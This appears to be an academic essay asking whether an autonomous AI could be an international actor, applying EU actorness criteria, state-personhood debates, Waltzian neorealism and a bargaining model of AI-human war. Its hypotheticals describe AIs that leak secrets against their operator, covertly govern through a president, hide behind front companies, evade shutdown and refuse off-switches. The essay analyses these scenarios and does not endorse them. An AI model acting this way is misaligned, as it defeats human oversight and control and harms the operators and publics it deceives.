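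The governing AI has strong autonomy, and its cohesion is strong as long as the payroll, the police dispatch and the central bank follow one policy. Its authority is moderate because the president still holds the legal power to issue decrees, and officials obey partly to get paid, which falls short of the acceptance that Groenleer and van Schaik mean by informal authority. While the AI rules through the president, it fails the recognition criterion because ambassadors address the president. If it ruled openly and ambassadors dealt with it directly, it would fail none of the four criteria.

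Weak authority is the easiest failure to discount, because an entity can be an actor without legal competence, as Al Qaeda was. A rogue or self-sustaining AI could likewise be an actor while operating outside the law. Weak autonomy is more serious, because an entity with no aims of its own only carries out someone else's.

### Whether being treated as an actor is enough

Some authors already describe AI as an actor. In *The Phenomenon of Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Modern International Processes*, Bakhturidze and Baranov (2026) use three criteria for actorhood: resources, autonomy, and legitimacy in the eyes of the international community. They conclude that AI is becoming a full participant in international relations because it changes diplomacy, war and the meaning of sovereignty.

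But they also write that AI still lacks autonomy, one of their three criteria. Most of their evidence concerns states that use AI, for example to forecast crises or check draft treaties for contradictions. They predict that diplomats who master AI will replace those who do not, as one would expect with a powerful tool. Their conclusion works better as a forecast, and they report that experts think AI could well become a full participant.

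Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue more carefully that policymakers should treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They focus on how these systems function and set aside whether they have minds or intentions. For them, an entity functions as an actor when others must arrange their behavior around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. One of their examples is a bank that freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it. They cite corporations as a precedent, since people bargained with companies and regulated them without first settling whether a company has a mind.

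Research on the Union gives this approach some support. Wunderlich argues that dealing with an entity as a collective actor already grants it some recognition and strengthens its identity as an actor. Gehring, Oberthur and Mühleck (2013) ask when other parties gain an interest in recognizing the Union, and use the answer to explain why only some international institutions treat it as a relevant actor. But they also require the Union to have some autonomy. According to Avramidis's account of their argument, the Union's actions would otherwise merely reflect its members' intentions, and observers would attribute those actions to the members.

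Treatment by others is too weak a test on its own, because a traffic light would pass it even though the city sets the light's timing. Drivers arrange their behavior around the light, treat red as a decision that needs a response, and cannot easily override it. The light also has clear boundaries and distinct outputs, which Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues require in order to exclude markets and cultures. They could answer, as they do when contrasting AI systems with traditional software, that AI systems do more than execute predefined instructions. But that answer depends on how the system works, not only on how others treat it.

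Some of their examples also show owners overriding a system completely. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, and dropped it after a public outcry. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that the legitimacy of AI is "entirely derivative" and comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. A supervised AI could therefore pass their test in daily use even though outsiders would still have to deal with its owner. That may be enough for their purpose of finding where domestic institutions need new checks on power, but a foreign ministry that wants to know whom to deter or bargain with needs a stricter test.

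An entity can also be an actor without anyone treating it as one. Customers of the self-sustaining AI would take its front companies for the actors, even though the AI would be setting the prices. Being treated as an actor can help an entity act by bringing it contracts, money and invitations to talks, but it cannot give the entity aims that it lacks.

### Objections to the criteria

Critics object that scholars built these criteria around a single case. Sjöstedt's list assumed institutions much like a state's, and Jupille and Caporaso's idea of authority assumes members that can delegate it. An AI system has no such members. Wunderlich proposes more general criteria (identity, recognition, presence, institutionalization and capability) for states, companies and civil society groups. A large company, for instance, may have a strong presence in finance and almost none in security. Mark Rhinard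 and Erik Brattberg compared the Union with the United States in the relief effort after the 2010 Haiti earthquake, so researchers can at least apply the approach to a state. None of these entities can copy itself, as an AI system might, so cohesion may need more rethinking for AI than the other criteria.

The criteria also overlap, and Groen, Niemann and Oberthür (2012) acknowledge that such factors are hard to separate neatly. For example, the Union's legal authority over trade leads other countries to negotiate with it, which also raises its recognition, so the same fact counts toward two criteria. One remedy is to use fewer criteria. Groen and Niemann kept only coherence and autonomy in their study of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where they found the Union's actorness no more than moderate. Groenleer and van Schaik keep all four criteria and accept that the criteria depend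 on one another, since an autonomous entity that nobody recognizes cannot have a high degree of actorness.

Neither approach justifies adding up the scores, as Avramidis does with one point for weak, two for moderate and three for strong. The separate scores are more informative than the total, because the supervised AI and the self-sustaining AI both get 7 points out of 12, although a ministry can switch off the supervised AI overnight and no single party can shut down the self-sustaining one.

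A high degree of actorness does not guarantee results. Niemann and Bretherton hold that an entity must be able to act before it can act effectively, but they reject any simple link between the two. Governments that insist on a common position may settle for the weakest policy they can all accept, and a united bloc can provoke resistance. Maurizio Carbone found that people working on European aid in sub-Saharan Africa thought the results did not justify the effort of coordinating it. According to Rhinard and Sjöstedt, many studies assumed that the Union had influence once it had a common policy. They propose to study the Union's performance and impact separately, and to trace how results in turn affect its ability to act.

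Defenders of the concept can also reply that a state is still an actor when it fails, as the United States was in Vietnam. Similarly, a self-sustaining AI that tried and failed to swing an election would still have acted toward a state, whereas navigation software can redirect a million drivers without any aim concerning states.

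## Actors as unified agents: the debate over states as persons and corporate agency

An entity can have recognition, authority and cohesion without having any aims of its own. Some scholars therefore define an actor as an entity that has a unified point of view and acts on it. Such an actor has beliefs, wants certain outcomes, and does what it expects will bring them about.

A person easily fits this definition, but a state may not. A newspaper report that France wants lower tariffs may describe something France itself wants, or it may be shorthand for what some French ministers and officials want. If only people can want things, neither France nor an AI system can be an actor. If France can want things too, then an entity without a brain of its own can have aims, and an AI system might be another example.

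### Wendt's case that states are persons

Alexander Wendt thinks that sentences ascribing beliefs and interests to states can be literally true. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, treats "actor" and "person" as synonyms and observes that scholars of almost every school write about states in this way. When pressed, though, most of them say that states are persons only in an "as if" sense. Even the realist Robert Gilpin concluded that "the state does not really exist".

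Wendt traces this retreat to physicalism, the view that reality is ultimately physical. Brains are physical objects and states are not, so beliefs seem to belong only to the people in a state. Wendt replies that treating states as persons explains a great deal, and that it would be a miracle if theories that do so worked this well while referring to nothing real. This argument is not decisive, because astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for centuries using a system of circles that did not exist.

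Wendt therefore also tries to show how a state could be a person. He considers only a state's internal properties, because social convention can make almost anything a person. Medieval European courts, for example, put animals on trial, with juries and punishments, though the animals understood none of it. Wendt's three tests of full personhood are whether something is an intentional system (one that acts on its beliefs and goals), an organism, and a subject of conscious experience.

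On the first test, Wendt's main opponents are reductionists such as the philosopher Michael Bratman. In their account, a group intends something when its members intend it, know that the others do, and know that the others know. Wendt collects several objections. The account is circular for states, because it builds a state's intentions from those of its citizens, and nobody is a citizen without a state. A state's intention can also outlast every person who first held it. People can intend only what they can control, and no individual can wage a war or impose sanctions. A reductionist could reply that each soldier intends only to do his or her part. A harder objection to answer is that a group can intend something that none of its members intends, for example when they all go along with a policy because the decision rules require it.

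Wendt argues instead that a state's intentions supervene on those of its members. Two states whose members had the same intentions would have the same state intentions, but different combinations of members' intentions could also produce the same state intention. A state therefore depends on people, but not on any particular people. Wendt prefers a stronger view, in which people's intentions also depend on the meanings their group shares. He points out that a state knows how to fight a modern war although nobody in it knows all the tasks involved. But he thinks supervenience is enough to show that states really are intentional systems.

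States do less well on the other two tests. Like an organism, a state maintains a boundary, resists decay and ignores most of the information that reaches it. But it does not reproduce genetically, and its citizens can survive its collapse, whereas a rat's leg dies when cut off. Wendt concludes that a state is at most a superorganism, like a beehive. Neumann (2004) objected to this way of thinking in *Beware of organicism*. By Wendt's account, Neumann feared that it favors finished entities over the relations that produce them. Wendt answered that organisms, too, have to keep producing their own boundaries.

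Wendt finds no way to reconcile state consciousness with physicalism. When a state is angry, individuals feel the anger on its behalf. In *What's it like to be a state?*, Lerner grants that nobody can yet know whether a state has experiences that its inhabitants cannot detect, but argues that scholars could still usefully work with a pragmatic notion of state consciousness. A critic replied in Duck of Minerva's *Awkward States* that talk of minds gives more satisfying answers when it is about human beings.

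Wendt's first test matters most for AI, because he thinks passing it is enough to justify the way scholars already treat states. He notes that the test does not depend on what a thing is made of, and that the rational actor model fits machines as well as animals. He expected most people to deny that machines could be persons, partly because machines seem unlikely ever to feel anything. But his own physicalist argument denies feelings to states, and he still counts them as actors. Someone who accepts that argument cannot exclude an AI system merely because it lacks consciousness. However, Wendt requires a specifically human or "intelligent" kind of intentionality, and admits he cannot say precisely what that is.

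The conference paper *Moral Agents, ‘Living Machines’, but Not People* (2026) criticizes the habit of defending a state's agency by showing how closely the state resembles a human being. It treats flesh-and-blood, institutional and synthetic agents as separate types. Toni Erskine also applied this division to moral agency at a 2025 Oxford conference, according to the program of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025).

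### The reply that only people act

Colin Wight agreed with Wendt that "the state is real," but argued in a 2004 reply to him that "it is not a person" (quoted in Franke and Roos 2010, *Actor, structure, process*). For Wight, a state is a set of structures that gives certain people powers they would otherwise lack. A president can order an air strike because of the office, but the president still gives the order. In his view, all state activity is the activity of particular people in particular social settings.

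Wendt's critics can explain outcomes that nobody intended without attributing a mind to the state. If three ministries each pursue their own plans and the country drifts into a war that none of them wanted, the critics would call the war an unintended consequence of what people did. This explains an accidental war better than a state mind does. It works less well when a government follows a policy for decades and adjusts its methods whenever it meets an obstacle, because unintended consequences do not usually show that kind of correction.

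Franke and Roos go further than Wight and argue that states are not actors of any kind. They describe states as "structures of corporate practice", which cannot be reduced to their members but have no intentions and cause nothing by themselves. In their view, only human beings act, because only they combine a body, the ability to reflect on themselves, and an aptitude for abduction (forming new hypotheses to explain surprising facts). An AI system would also fail this test, but the reasons have become weaker since 2010. AI agents now solve hard mathematical problems, which they could hardly do without trying out new hypotheses. The main remaining reason is that they lack a body, and Franke and Roos would need to explain why an entity needs one to have aims regarding other states.

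Peter Lomas objected on different grounds. In *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), he doubted that any state is, in practice, the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and he would be suspicious of one that was. This is a fair point about actual governments, whose ministries often work against one another. But people are also inconsistent, and we still regard them as capable of acting.

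Other scholars speak of states as persons without claiming that they are. *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism*, which is skeptical of this practice, explains that these scholars follow the economist Milton Friedman, who judged an assumption by the predictions it yields. On this view, if treating China as a person generates hypotheses that the evidence supports, it does not matter whether China is one.

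Sean Fleming's *Artificial persons and attributed actions* also examines how to read a sentence such as "North Korea conducted a nuclear test" rather than what a state is. It uses Thomas Hobbes's theory of attributed action, in which a state acts when someone with the authority to represent it acts in its name. Hobbes thought that an overseer could represent even a bridge in this way. Since a bridge has no aims, the theory can make sense of the sentence about North Korea without showing that North Korea has any.

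The useful-fiction view is harder to apply to AI agents than to states. "France wants lower tariffs" can be shorthand because some French officials really do want them. If an AI agent leaks cables against its operator's wishes, no official wants what the AI seems to want, so the shorthand would have to refer to calculations inside a computer. A skeptic can accept this and say that the AI "wants" things only as a chess program "wants" to take a queen. That claim about machines needs its own defense, because the argument about states relied on the humans inside them.

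Wight (2009), in *Agency*, explains why scholars of international relations have rarely examined closely whether the state is an agent. If it is not, he writes, the distinction between international theory and political theory collapses. Scholars therefore have a professional reason to believe in state agency, but that reason is not evidence that the belief is true.

### How a group can reject what most of its members believe

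The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out a precise theory of how a group can have a view of its own in *Group Agency* (2011). List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives three conditions for agency in the philosophical sense: representation, goals, and the capacity to act. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three.

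Most collections of people do not meet the criteria for agency. A crowd of pedestrians has no goal, and List argues that even workers on strike remain separate agents who cooperate. A firm, a court or a state can qualify if its organization gives it beliefs and goals that fit together. Problems arise when a group tries to form those beliefs by majority vote.

Suppose three ministers form a war cabinet. They vote on whether a neighboring state is about to attack (p), whether their country should mobilize its army if an attack is coming (if p then q), and whether it should mobilize (q).

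| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign minister | Yes | No | No |
| Finance minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A cabinet that decides by majority vote can contradict itself even when each minister is consistent. In a cabinet of three, the foreign minister expects an attack but would answer it with diplomacy, the finance minister would mobilize against an attack but does not expect one, and the third minister expects an attack and would mobilize. The cabinet therefore decides, by two votes to one each time, that an attack is coming, that an attack calls for mobilization, and that the country should not mobilize. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma.

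A cabinet that let all three votes stand could not act on its beliefs, because they would imply both that it should mobilize and that it should not. An ally asking about its intentions would get a different answer depending on which vote the cabinet consulted. To have a single point of view, the cabinet has to override the majority on at least one question. It can vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, in which case the army mobilizes although two of the three ministers oppose mobilizing. Or it can keep the vote against mobilizing and give up one of the premises, even though two ministers accept it.

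Groups can't avoid the problem by spreading the votes over time. If the cabinet accepted p in January and the conditional in March, it would have to decide in June whether its earlier votes bound it. Contradictions can also arise unnoticed because governments divide such questions among institutions. An intelligence service judges whether an attack is coming, the general staff plans the response, and parliament votes on mobilization.

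With more premises, a group can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. For example, three ministers might agree that their state should join an alliance only if doing so is lawful, affordable and militarily useful. One minister thinks it is unlawful, another thinks it is too expensive, and the third thinks it is useless, but each accepts the other two points. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so a cabinet that bases its decision on those votes joins the alliance, although all three ministers think it should stay out.

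In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of individual views, give every member equal weight and treat every question in the same way. For connected questions like those before the war cabinet, no such procedure can guarantee that the group answers all of them consistently. A group can still be consistent, but its view on a question will not always be determined by its members' views on that question alone. The members' views still determine the group's view, in the sense of Wendt's supervenience, but only when their views on all the questions are taken together.

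This result undermines the simple idea that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. It does not by itself prove that the group is an agent, because a spreadsheet could apply the same rule and produce the same conclusions. To fill this gap, List argues that if social scientists cannot explain what certain groups do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them, they have a provisional reason to think those groups really have them. Critics such as Wight would deny that such explanations need to ascribe goals and beliefs to groups, and the issue remains open. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, again asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals came to coordinate their intentions.

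### Group agents as the first artificial agents

In his 2021 paper, List describes group agents as a special case of AI in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. On this view, agency can run on biological hardware, as in humans and other animals, on electronic hardware, as in robots, or on social hardware, as in firms and states. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), published in *Q&A* in October, List said that group agents were arguably humanity's first artificial agents and gave the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest that survive.

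List uses this precedent mainly to think about responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987 and almost 200 people died, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. One remedy for such a "responsibility gap" is to hold the company itself responsible. List thinks similar gaps will arise when an autonomous AI system causes harm even though everyone around it was careful. He proposes that regulators allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has taken on the liability. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because such AI is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

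In the interview, List called the treatment of group agents a template but said that not all of it carries over. He noted that a court can punish a company by taking its assets, but it is less clear how anyone would punish an AI system. A foreign ministry trying to deter an AI system would face the same difficulty. The self-sustaining AI has income and servers to lose, but the rogue AI owns nothing, so threatening it would mean threatening to shut it down.

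The interviewers also asked whether groups of AI agents were showing early signs of group agency. List brought up a study by Nicholas Miller, who combined the exam answers of a university class into an imaginary student that always gave the class's most common answer. The imaginary student did much better on average than the real students. Pooling answers can therefore make a group more competent without making it an agent, since Miller's imaginary student had no goals and did nothing.

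### Whether the precedent holds for AI

There is a serious argument that a state can be an actor even if an AI system cannot. Every act of a state depends on people who understand what they are doing and can refuse. Wendt cites the collapse of the Soviet Union, when the people who had sustained its intentions stopped doing so, as evidence that group intentions always depend on individuals. A state's goals may therefore be real only because human goals are real, and an AI system contains no humans from whom it could acquire goals in this way.

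*Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) describes the theory of action behind this argument. In the narrow sense of agency, which Longin associates with the philosopher Donald Davidson, an agent's own beliefs and desires must cause its actions. Longin held that the AI systems of the time had only representations that came from their developers, as the meaning of a map comes from the mapmaker. A much broader definition requires only that a system be distinct from its environment and act on it according to some goal. Every AI system meets that definition, but so does a biological cell. Longin therefore proposes degrees of agency between the two definitions.

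The comparison can also favor AI. The main doubt about states is that their beliefs and goals might be just those of their members. List points out that this doubt does not arise for an autonomous AI system, because people design it and set it running but are not parts of it. Human attitudes cause the system's attitudes without constituting them. Parents likewise shape their children, but the children's decisions as adults are their own. List adds that such systems could become more autonomous than group agents, since a company can act only through its members.

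List's argument removes an objection to AI agency, but it does not show that an AI system has goals. Nobody doubts that there are goals behind a state's actions, and the dispute is about whether they belong to the state or to its people. An AI acting against its operator's wishes has no human members to whom the goals could belong, so the dispute is about whether it has goals at all. The precedent of the state helps less with that question than List's phrase "artificial agents" suggests.

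The philosopher Daniel Dennett counted anything as an intentional system if others could reliably predict a wide range of its behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. List accepts successful prediction as evidence of agency, but he also requires that an agent actually have representations and goals. The evidence is strongest when a system tries new ways to reach the same goal after the old ones are blocked. It is weaker when the apparent goal changes with the wording of a request, as it can with current AI models. Unlike a state, an AI system does not have to combine the views of several ministers, but its answers can still contradict one another, so its unity also needs checking.

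The supervised AI that negotiates over fishing rights probably meets List's three conditions. Its aims are still the ministry's, though, so it is an agent but not an actor in its own right.

The cloud company's aims could not explain the rogue AI's behavior, since the company wants its customers' cables kept secret. A software fault might also leak cables, but it would not bargain for favors or look for another route after engineers closed the first. If the AI did both, it would have a better claim to be an actor under this criterion than under the tests from the study of the European Union, where its dependence on the company's machines counted against it. That dependence limits how long the AI can pursue its aims, but does not make those aims the company's.

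The self-sustaining AI might not be a unified agent. Its copies in a dozen countries might resolve conflicts between their plans and then all act on the result, as the war cabinet has to. If they did not, they would be like List's strikers, who produce a joint effect but remain separate agents.

A governing AI might be part of the state or a second actor within its government. List expects the boundaries between social and electronic hardware to blur. A state whose AI resolved contradictions between its ministries would be a more unified actor than before, and the AI might be only a part of that state, as a cabinet office is. The AI would have a claim to be a separate actor if it pursued aims that the rest of the government did not share, for example by using treasury money to buy computing power abroad that no official had asked for.

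## Whether structural realism would count an autonomous AI as a unit like a state

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism (also called neorealism), assumes that states act as unified agents. Waltz made this assumption to simplify his theory and did not try to show that states have minds, because he thought their situation explains more of their behavior than their inner workings do. He called the parts of the international system its units. An AI outside human control would matter to his theory if it became one of these units or grew too powerful for the theory to leave out.

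### Waltz's theory step by step

Waltz defines a political structure by the principle that orders its parts, the functions the parts perform, and the distribution of capabilities among them.

For Waltz, the ordering principle within a country is hierarchy, since a ministry takes orders from the cabinet, but between countries it is anarchy. He assumes that states want at least to survive, so under anarchy each must look after itself, which he calls self-help. He compares this with a market, which firms create by pursuing their own profits. Competition then constrains all of them, including those that would prefer to compete less. States that ignore their rivals' successful methods likewise tend to fall behind.

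The parts of a hierarchy can specialize, so courts judge and armies fight. Specialization is dangerous under anarchy, because a country that left its defense to a neighbor would depend on that neighbor to survive. Waltz concludes that states end up as "like units", which perform the same functions and differ mainly in power. Denmark and China both make laws, collect taxes, run police forces and maintain armies, although China does so on a much larger scale. *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (Ruggie 1983) explains that Waltz then drops function from his description of international structure. As long as anarchy lasts, only the distribution of capabilities can change that structure, and Waltz measures it mainly by counting the great powers.

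Waltz defines a sovereign state as one that decides for itself how to cope with its internal and external problems, including whether to ask others for help and accept commitments in return. A weak state with only bad choices is still sovereign if it makes the choice itself. Waltz mentions neither recognition nor law in this definition.

Waltz accepted that states were not the only international actors, but he left the others out of his theory, much as an economist studying the car industry counts the large manufacturers and ignores the small workshops. He also argued that states last longer than other actors, set the rules for them, and can rewrite those rules in a crisis. He would have bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM. But he accepted that a theory centered on states would be inadequate if other actors came to rival the great powers, and not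 just a few weak states. This is a very demanding condition, but an AI could in principle meet it because it concerns power.

### Self-help without the functions of a state

The self-sustaining AI fits the self-help criterion well. It supports itself and cannot ask a government for protection without revealing what it is. It also satisfies Waltz's definition of sovereignty, because it decides for itself how to cope with its problems. The supervised AI leaves those decisions to the ministry, and the rogue AI makes them only until the company's engineers find it.

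The assumption about survival also carries over fairly easily. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, points out that an AI can promote almost any goal better if it has more power and resources and nobody can turn it off. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects the claim that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that current models have a wide range of humanlike motivations and do not pursue a single narrow goal. Waltz's market comparison suggests that an AI's motives may not matter much here, because an AI that neglected its income and servers would soon stop being self-sustaining, and the ones that lasted would be those that looked after themselves.

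Self-help is not enough to make an actor a unit, though. A drug cartel arms itself because it cannot sue its debtors or call the police, but Waltz would not have counted it as a unit.

Like a cartel, the self-sustaining AI does not perform the same functions as a state. It earns its money from customers who can go elsewhere, whereas a state can compel its residents to pay taxes. It does not police a population, and it defends only its own operation.

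The governing AI carries out a state's functions, since it runs the payroll, police dispatch and central bank. But Waltz deliberately ignored differences in government, and counted monarchies, democracies and communist dictatorships in the same way. The small country would still be one unit, with an AI making the decisions that a cabinet used to make. The count might change if one AI ruled three countries through three presidents. None of the three would decide for itself how to cope with its problems, which would be a reason to treat them as a single unit even though each had a seat at the United Nations.

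### What Waltz's list of capabilities would mean for an AI

Waltz ranks states by their population, territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, political stability and competence. All of these are easy to recognize in a state but must be adapted somewhat to apply to an AI.

Population gives a state workers and soldiers. An AI's instances could do much of the same work. Their number would depend on how many chips the AI could use, and it can change within a day. Territory gives a state room to retreat and a place for its people and industry. Spreading over a dozen countries would give an AI some protection, but every site would be on land that a state polices.

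A state's resources include farmland, oil and minerals. An AI mainly needs electricity and advanced chips, and would have to buy both. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could cut off an AI's supply more easily than they could cut off a large country's resources. The AI's economic capability would be its income from work such as programming. Even if it earned billions of dollars a year, it would be comparable to a large company, and Waltz did not count companies as units.

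As for military strength, Goldstein thinks AI systems with roughly human abilities could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks, and chemical and biological terrorism. Germs and poison gas might not harm the AI itself. These attacks can do great damage, but an AI would need soldiers or robots to occupy a city.

Political stability means that a state is not about to break up or lose its government. An AI would have the equivalent if its instances kept working toward the same ends after retraining or a change of task. An AI would probably score highest on competence, because it could plan, negotiate and write software in thousands of places at once.

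Waltz held that a state's rank depends on all these items together, so great competence would not make up for a lack of territory and resources. This is reasonable for states because their capabilities depend on one another. For example, the people who pay for the army live on the territory. His view is less convincing for an AI that could shut down a power grid through competence alone.

An AI's power would also be harder to estimate than a state's. Arsenault criticizes a model that measures states' AI power by their patents, innovation scores and technology exports, because software is largely invisible and patents can represent very different abilities. A self-sustaining AI would not file patents and would have good reason to hide its servers.

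### Theories that allow unlike units

Ruggie's main objection to Waltz was that medieval Europe, an anarchy by Waltz's own account, differed from modern Europe in more than the distribution of power. Besides kings, people regarded the papacy, the empire, cities, trading leagues and even universities as legitimate political actors for some purposes. Any of these might obtain the right to send envoys, depending on its rank and the business at hand.

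Ruggie thought Waltz had misunderstood the sociological term "differentiation". Waltz took it to mean differences in function between units, whereas Ruggie took it to mean the basis on which units are separate. Modern states are separate because each claims exclusive authority within its borders. Medieval authorities overlapped, so several lords could hold title to the same land, and two rulers could each be the other's vassal for different estates. Ruggie called the medieval arrangement "heteronomous".

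The self-sustaining AI would fit the medieval pattern better than the modern one. It would operate in a dozen countries, partly subject to the laws of each, and would have exclusive authority in none. If governments came to accept dealings with it, Ruggie's approach would let it count as a legitimate actor of a different kind from a state, as a trading league was. One such AI would not make the whole system heteronomous, because that would also require overlapping authority over people, for example if a city's residents owed some duties to their government and others to an AI that ran their water and electricity.

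In *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993), Buzan, Jones and Little also restore the component that Waltz dropped. They allow for anarchies in which units perform different functions, so they could call the self-sustaining AI an unlike unit. They also separate kinds of power, so an actor can be strong in one and weak in another. This removes the problem with Waltz's combined ranking. Finally, they add "interaction capacity", the technology and institutions that determine how much units can do to and with one another. A supervised AI would belong under this heading, along with railways and the telegraph. A later article, *Differentiation* (2010), develops this approach with ideas from sociology and anthropology.

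States may not be as alike as Waltz claimed. Donnelly (2023) observes in *Functional Differentiation and Distribution of Capabilities* that Waltz himself gave great powers the job of managing the international system, a job lesser powers do not have. If states can perform different functions and still be units, a difference in function is not enough to exclude an AI.

A theory that admits unlike units needs another criterion to avoid counting every company and church. Force is the obvious candidate, since Ruggie notes that states are the main units in Waltz's theory because they hold the ultimate means of force. By this standard, an AI would count once states could no longer coerce it without unacceptable losses, whether or not it collected taxes.

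### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Some people in the AI industry already reason about AI as if it were a state. In his essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in about 2027. All of them are much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and they can think ten times as fast as other people. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

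The comparison illustrates what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a model that exceeds the best humans in most fields and can work for days or weeks without help. Millions of instances could run at once, on separate tasks or together.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) labels this passage "AI with nation-state power", but only one of Amodei's five worries concerns a country with aims of its own, which might try to dominate the world. In two others, the country follows instructions, so the actor would be whoever gives them. Terrorists might use its people as mercenaries, or a dictator or company might have built it to seize power. The remaining two worries, economic disruption and the side effects of very rapid change, would arise even if the country were peaceful.

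Amodei answers the objection that the geniuses have no bodies by arguing that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or build robots, and that people already carry out orders from others they have never met. This is a good answer to doubts about whether an AI could exert force, but it does not show that the AI would tax or police anyone. Amodei also admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something alien. That is a larger problem for the comparison than the missing bodies, since a completely obedient country would have no foreign policy of its own.

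### An AI in the bargaining model of war

Goldstein places an AI in the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. The requirements for a participant in this model are less demanding than those for a unit in Waltz's theory. In Goldstein's version, the AI must have goals that conflict with those of humans, must be able to anticipate what others will do, and must have roughly human-level power. A much weaker AI would pose little risk, and a vastly stronger one would have no reason to bargain with humans. The model is therefore useful only while AI power lies between these extremes, and that period might be short if capabilities rise quickly.

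An AI and humans are dividing resources worth 1. A war gives each side a chance of winning all of them, but in Fearon's version each side also subtracts its own loss from fighting, which can be set at 0.1. If both sides think the AI has a 0.5 chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. The AI will then accept any share of at least 0.4, and the humans will offer up to 0.6, which leaves them 0.4. Any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is at least as good as war for both.

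| AI's estimate of its chance of winning | Humans' estimate of the AI's chance | Least the AI will accept | Most the humans will offer | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |

If the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and the humans put it at 0.5, the AI wants at least 0.7 and the humans offer at most 0.6. They cannot agree, although both know that a war would waste 0.2 in total, 0.1 for each side. A deal fails whenever the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than the total waste, and here the gap is 0.3. A more destructive war would be easier to avoid. If it wasted 0.2 for each side, the AI would accept 0.6 and the humans would offer up to 0.7.

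In Goldstein's slightly different version, war destroys a share of the pot. If it destroys a fifth, an AI with the same estimate of 0.8 wants at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while the humans still offer at most 0.6, so there is still no split that both would accept.

Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and humans and AI have never fought a war to learn from. Humans may also think of AI systems as obedient tools and put their own chance of winning at 1. In the first version of the model, they would then offer at most 0.1. Failing to see that an AI had become an actor could therefore help cause a war with it.

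War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.2 this year and will be 0.8 next year, a pot worth 1 is at stake each year, and whoever wins a war this year takes both pots. If fighting loses each side 0.1, war now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the humans. If they wait, the AI will insist on at least 0.7 next year, leaving them 0.3. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would have only 1.3 in total. The AI could promise to take less next year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

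This is a commitment problem. One of Goldstein's examples from human conflict is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could build a bomb. Goldstein thinks the problem would be worse with AI, because its capabilities can jump suddenly and it may be able to improve itself. A compromise over an off-switch would be especially hard to reach, since an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

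Enemies at war may still limit the fighting by sparing each other's cities or stopping at a border. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, and its opponent gets 0.3. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can expect restraint because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. An AI might have neither, and its data centers might be inside human cities.

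Several of Goldstein's remedies would make AI systems more like states. They include a clear division between civilian and military AI, a territory such as Antarctica, a democratic government, and property and contract rights that would encourage trade. Waltz expected competition to make states alike, whereas Goldstein wants humans to make AI systems resemble states deliberately, so that each side has something the other can agree to spare.

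### What the model assumes about the two parties

The bargaining model assumes that each side has a single estimate of its chances of winning and makes a single decision. It treats humanity as one party, which is hard to reconcile with Waltz's account of anarchy, in which nobody can make agreements on behalf of all states. An AI might reach a deal with the United States that China had no obligation to keep.

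The AI side must also be able to accept a deal and make all its parts keep it, and it is a separate question whether many copies could do this as one party. If a tenth of the instances kept fighting, the humans would have made concessions without getting peace. Goldstein replies that the AI side's organization matters less than the structure of the game, and applies the model to a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, and a union or government of different ones. This claim is plausible for starting a war, because loosely organized rebels can fight one, and Goldstein notes that most wars today are civil wars. It is less plausible for ending a war, because an agreement is worth little if its signatories cannot control the rest of their side.

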